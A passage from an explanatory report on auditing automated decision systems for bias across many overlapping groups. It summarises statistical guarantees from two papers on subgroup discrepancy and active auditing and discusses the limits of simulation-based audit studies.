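A different measure can cover all the groups at once. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare each group's share of two sets of people, such as those a system selected and those it rejected, and report the largest difference. With p yes-or-no characteristics there are up to 3^p groups, because a group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore the characteristic. Němeček and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the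 true largest difference exceeds the measured one by no more than

4 × √( (2p + ln(2/δ)) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of people in the smaller set. To keep this margin to 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 78,000 people in each set for 10 characteristics and 142,000 for 20. The number of groups meanwhile rises from about 59,000 to 3.5 billion.

The guarantee is much less useful for small groups. Suppose a system selects half of all applicants, and a group makes up 0.1% of those selected and 0.3% of those rejected. The system selects only a quarter of that group, but the group's two shares differ by only 0.2 percentage points, far below the 5-point margin.

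In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study how many queries an auditor needs when she can only submit cases to a system. If she estimates each group's selection rate directly, the number of queries grows with k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε is the error she accepts.

In their method, each query contains one person from every group, and the owner reveals only how the decisions differ. The auditor starts with a set of possible patterns of differences and submits a query only if the remaining patterns disagree about the answer. Here ε is the share of such queries for which her final pattern would be wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Ajarra and Basu prove that the number of queries needed is

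at least max(D, min(s, 1/ε)) and at most min(s, D/ε),

where D and s measure how varied the possible patterns are. If D is 10, s is 100 and ε is 5%, the number is between 20 and 100. Halving ε at most doubles the upper limit, and the limit never exceeds s.

The saving depends on the auditor's starting set containing the true pattern. The proof also assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group. An auditor could treat each of the 2,520 combinations as a separate group, but every query would then need a person from every combination, and the results would not directly measure gaps for broader groups, such as all members of one religion.

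Any audit result is weaker evidence if the audited party can anticipate the test.

### What simulation cannot settle

An error rate from a simulation applies to a real audit only if the simulation resembles the real system. In Jafta and colleagues' simulated cities, the area where a person lived directly affected the decision, but the person's own group membership did not. The results therefore do not provide a miss rate for audits of a lender that treats two neighbours differently because of their race. The simulated decision systems also never learned from earlier decisions, so the study cannot show how often an auditor would miss interaction bias.

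Researchers can make a simulation more realistic by using real people and locations and simulating only the decisions, as step 5 of the audit does. They can also vary the settings to see which ones affect the error rates. But they still have to assume how a fair system would decide, and they cannot check that assumption against the recorded decisions, because those decisions come from the system being audited.

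A simulation also depends on an assumed definition of fairness. Jafta and colleagues accept that flood insurance may cost more in a wet area than in a desert, but object to lowering people's credit scores because they live in a poor neighbourhood. Location might predict losses accurately in both cases. Simulations could show an auditor how reliably she can detect violations of a rule about using location, but not whether an insurer or a lender ought to follow that rule.
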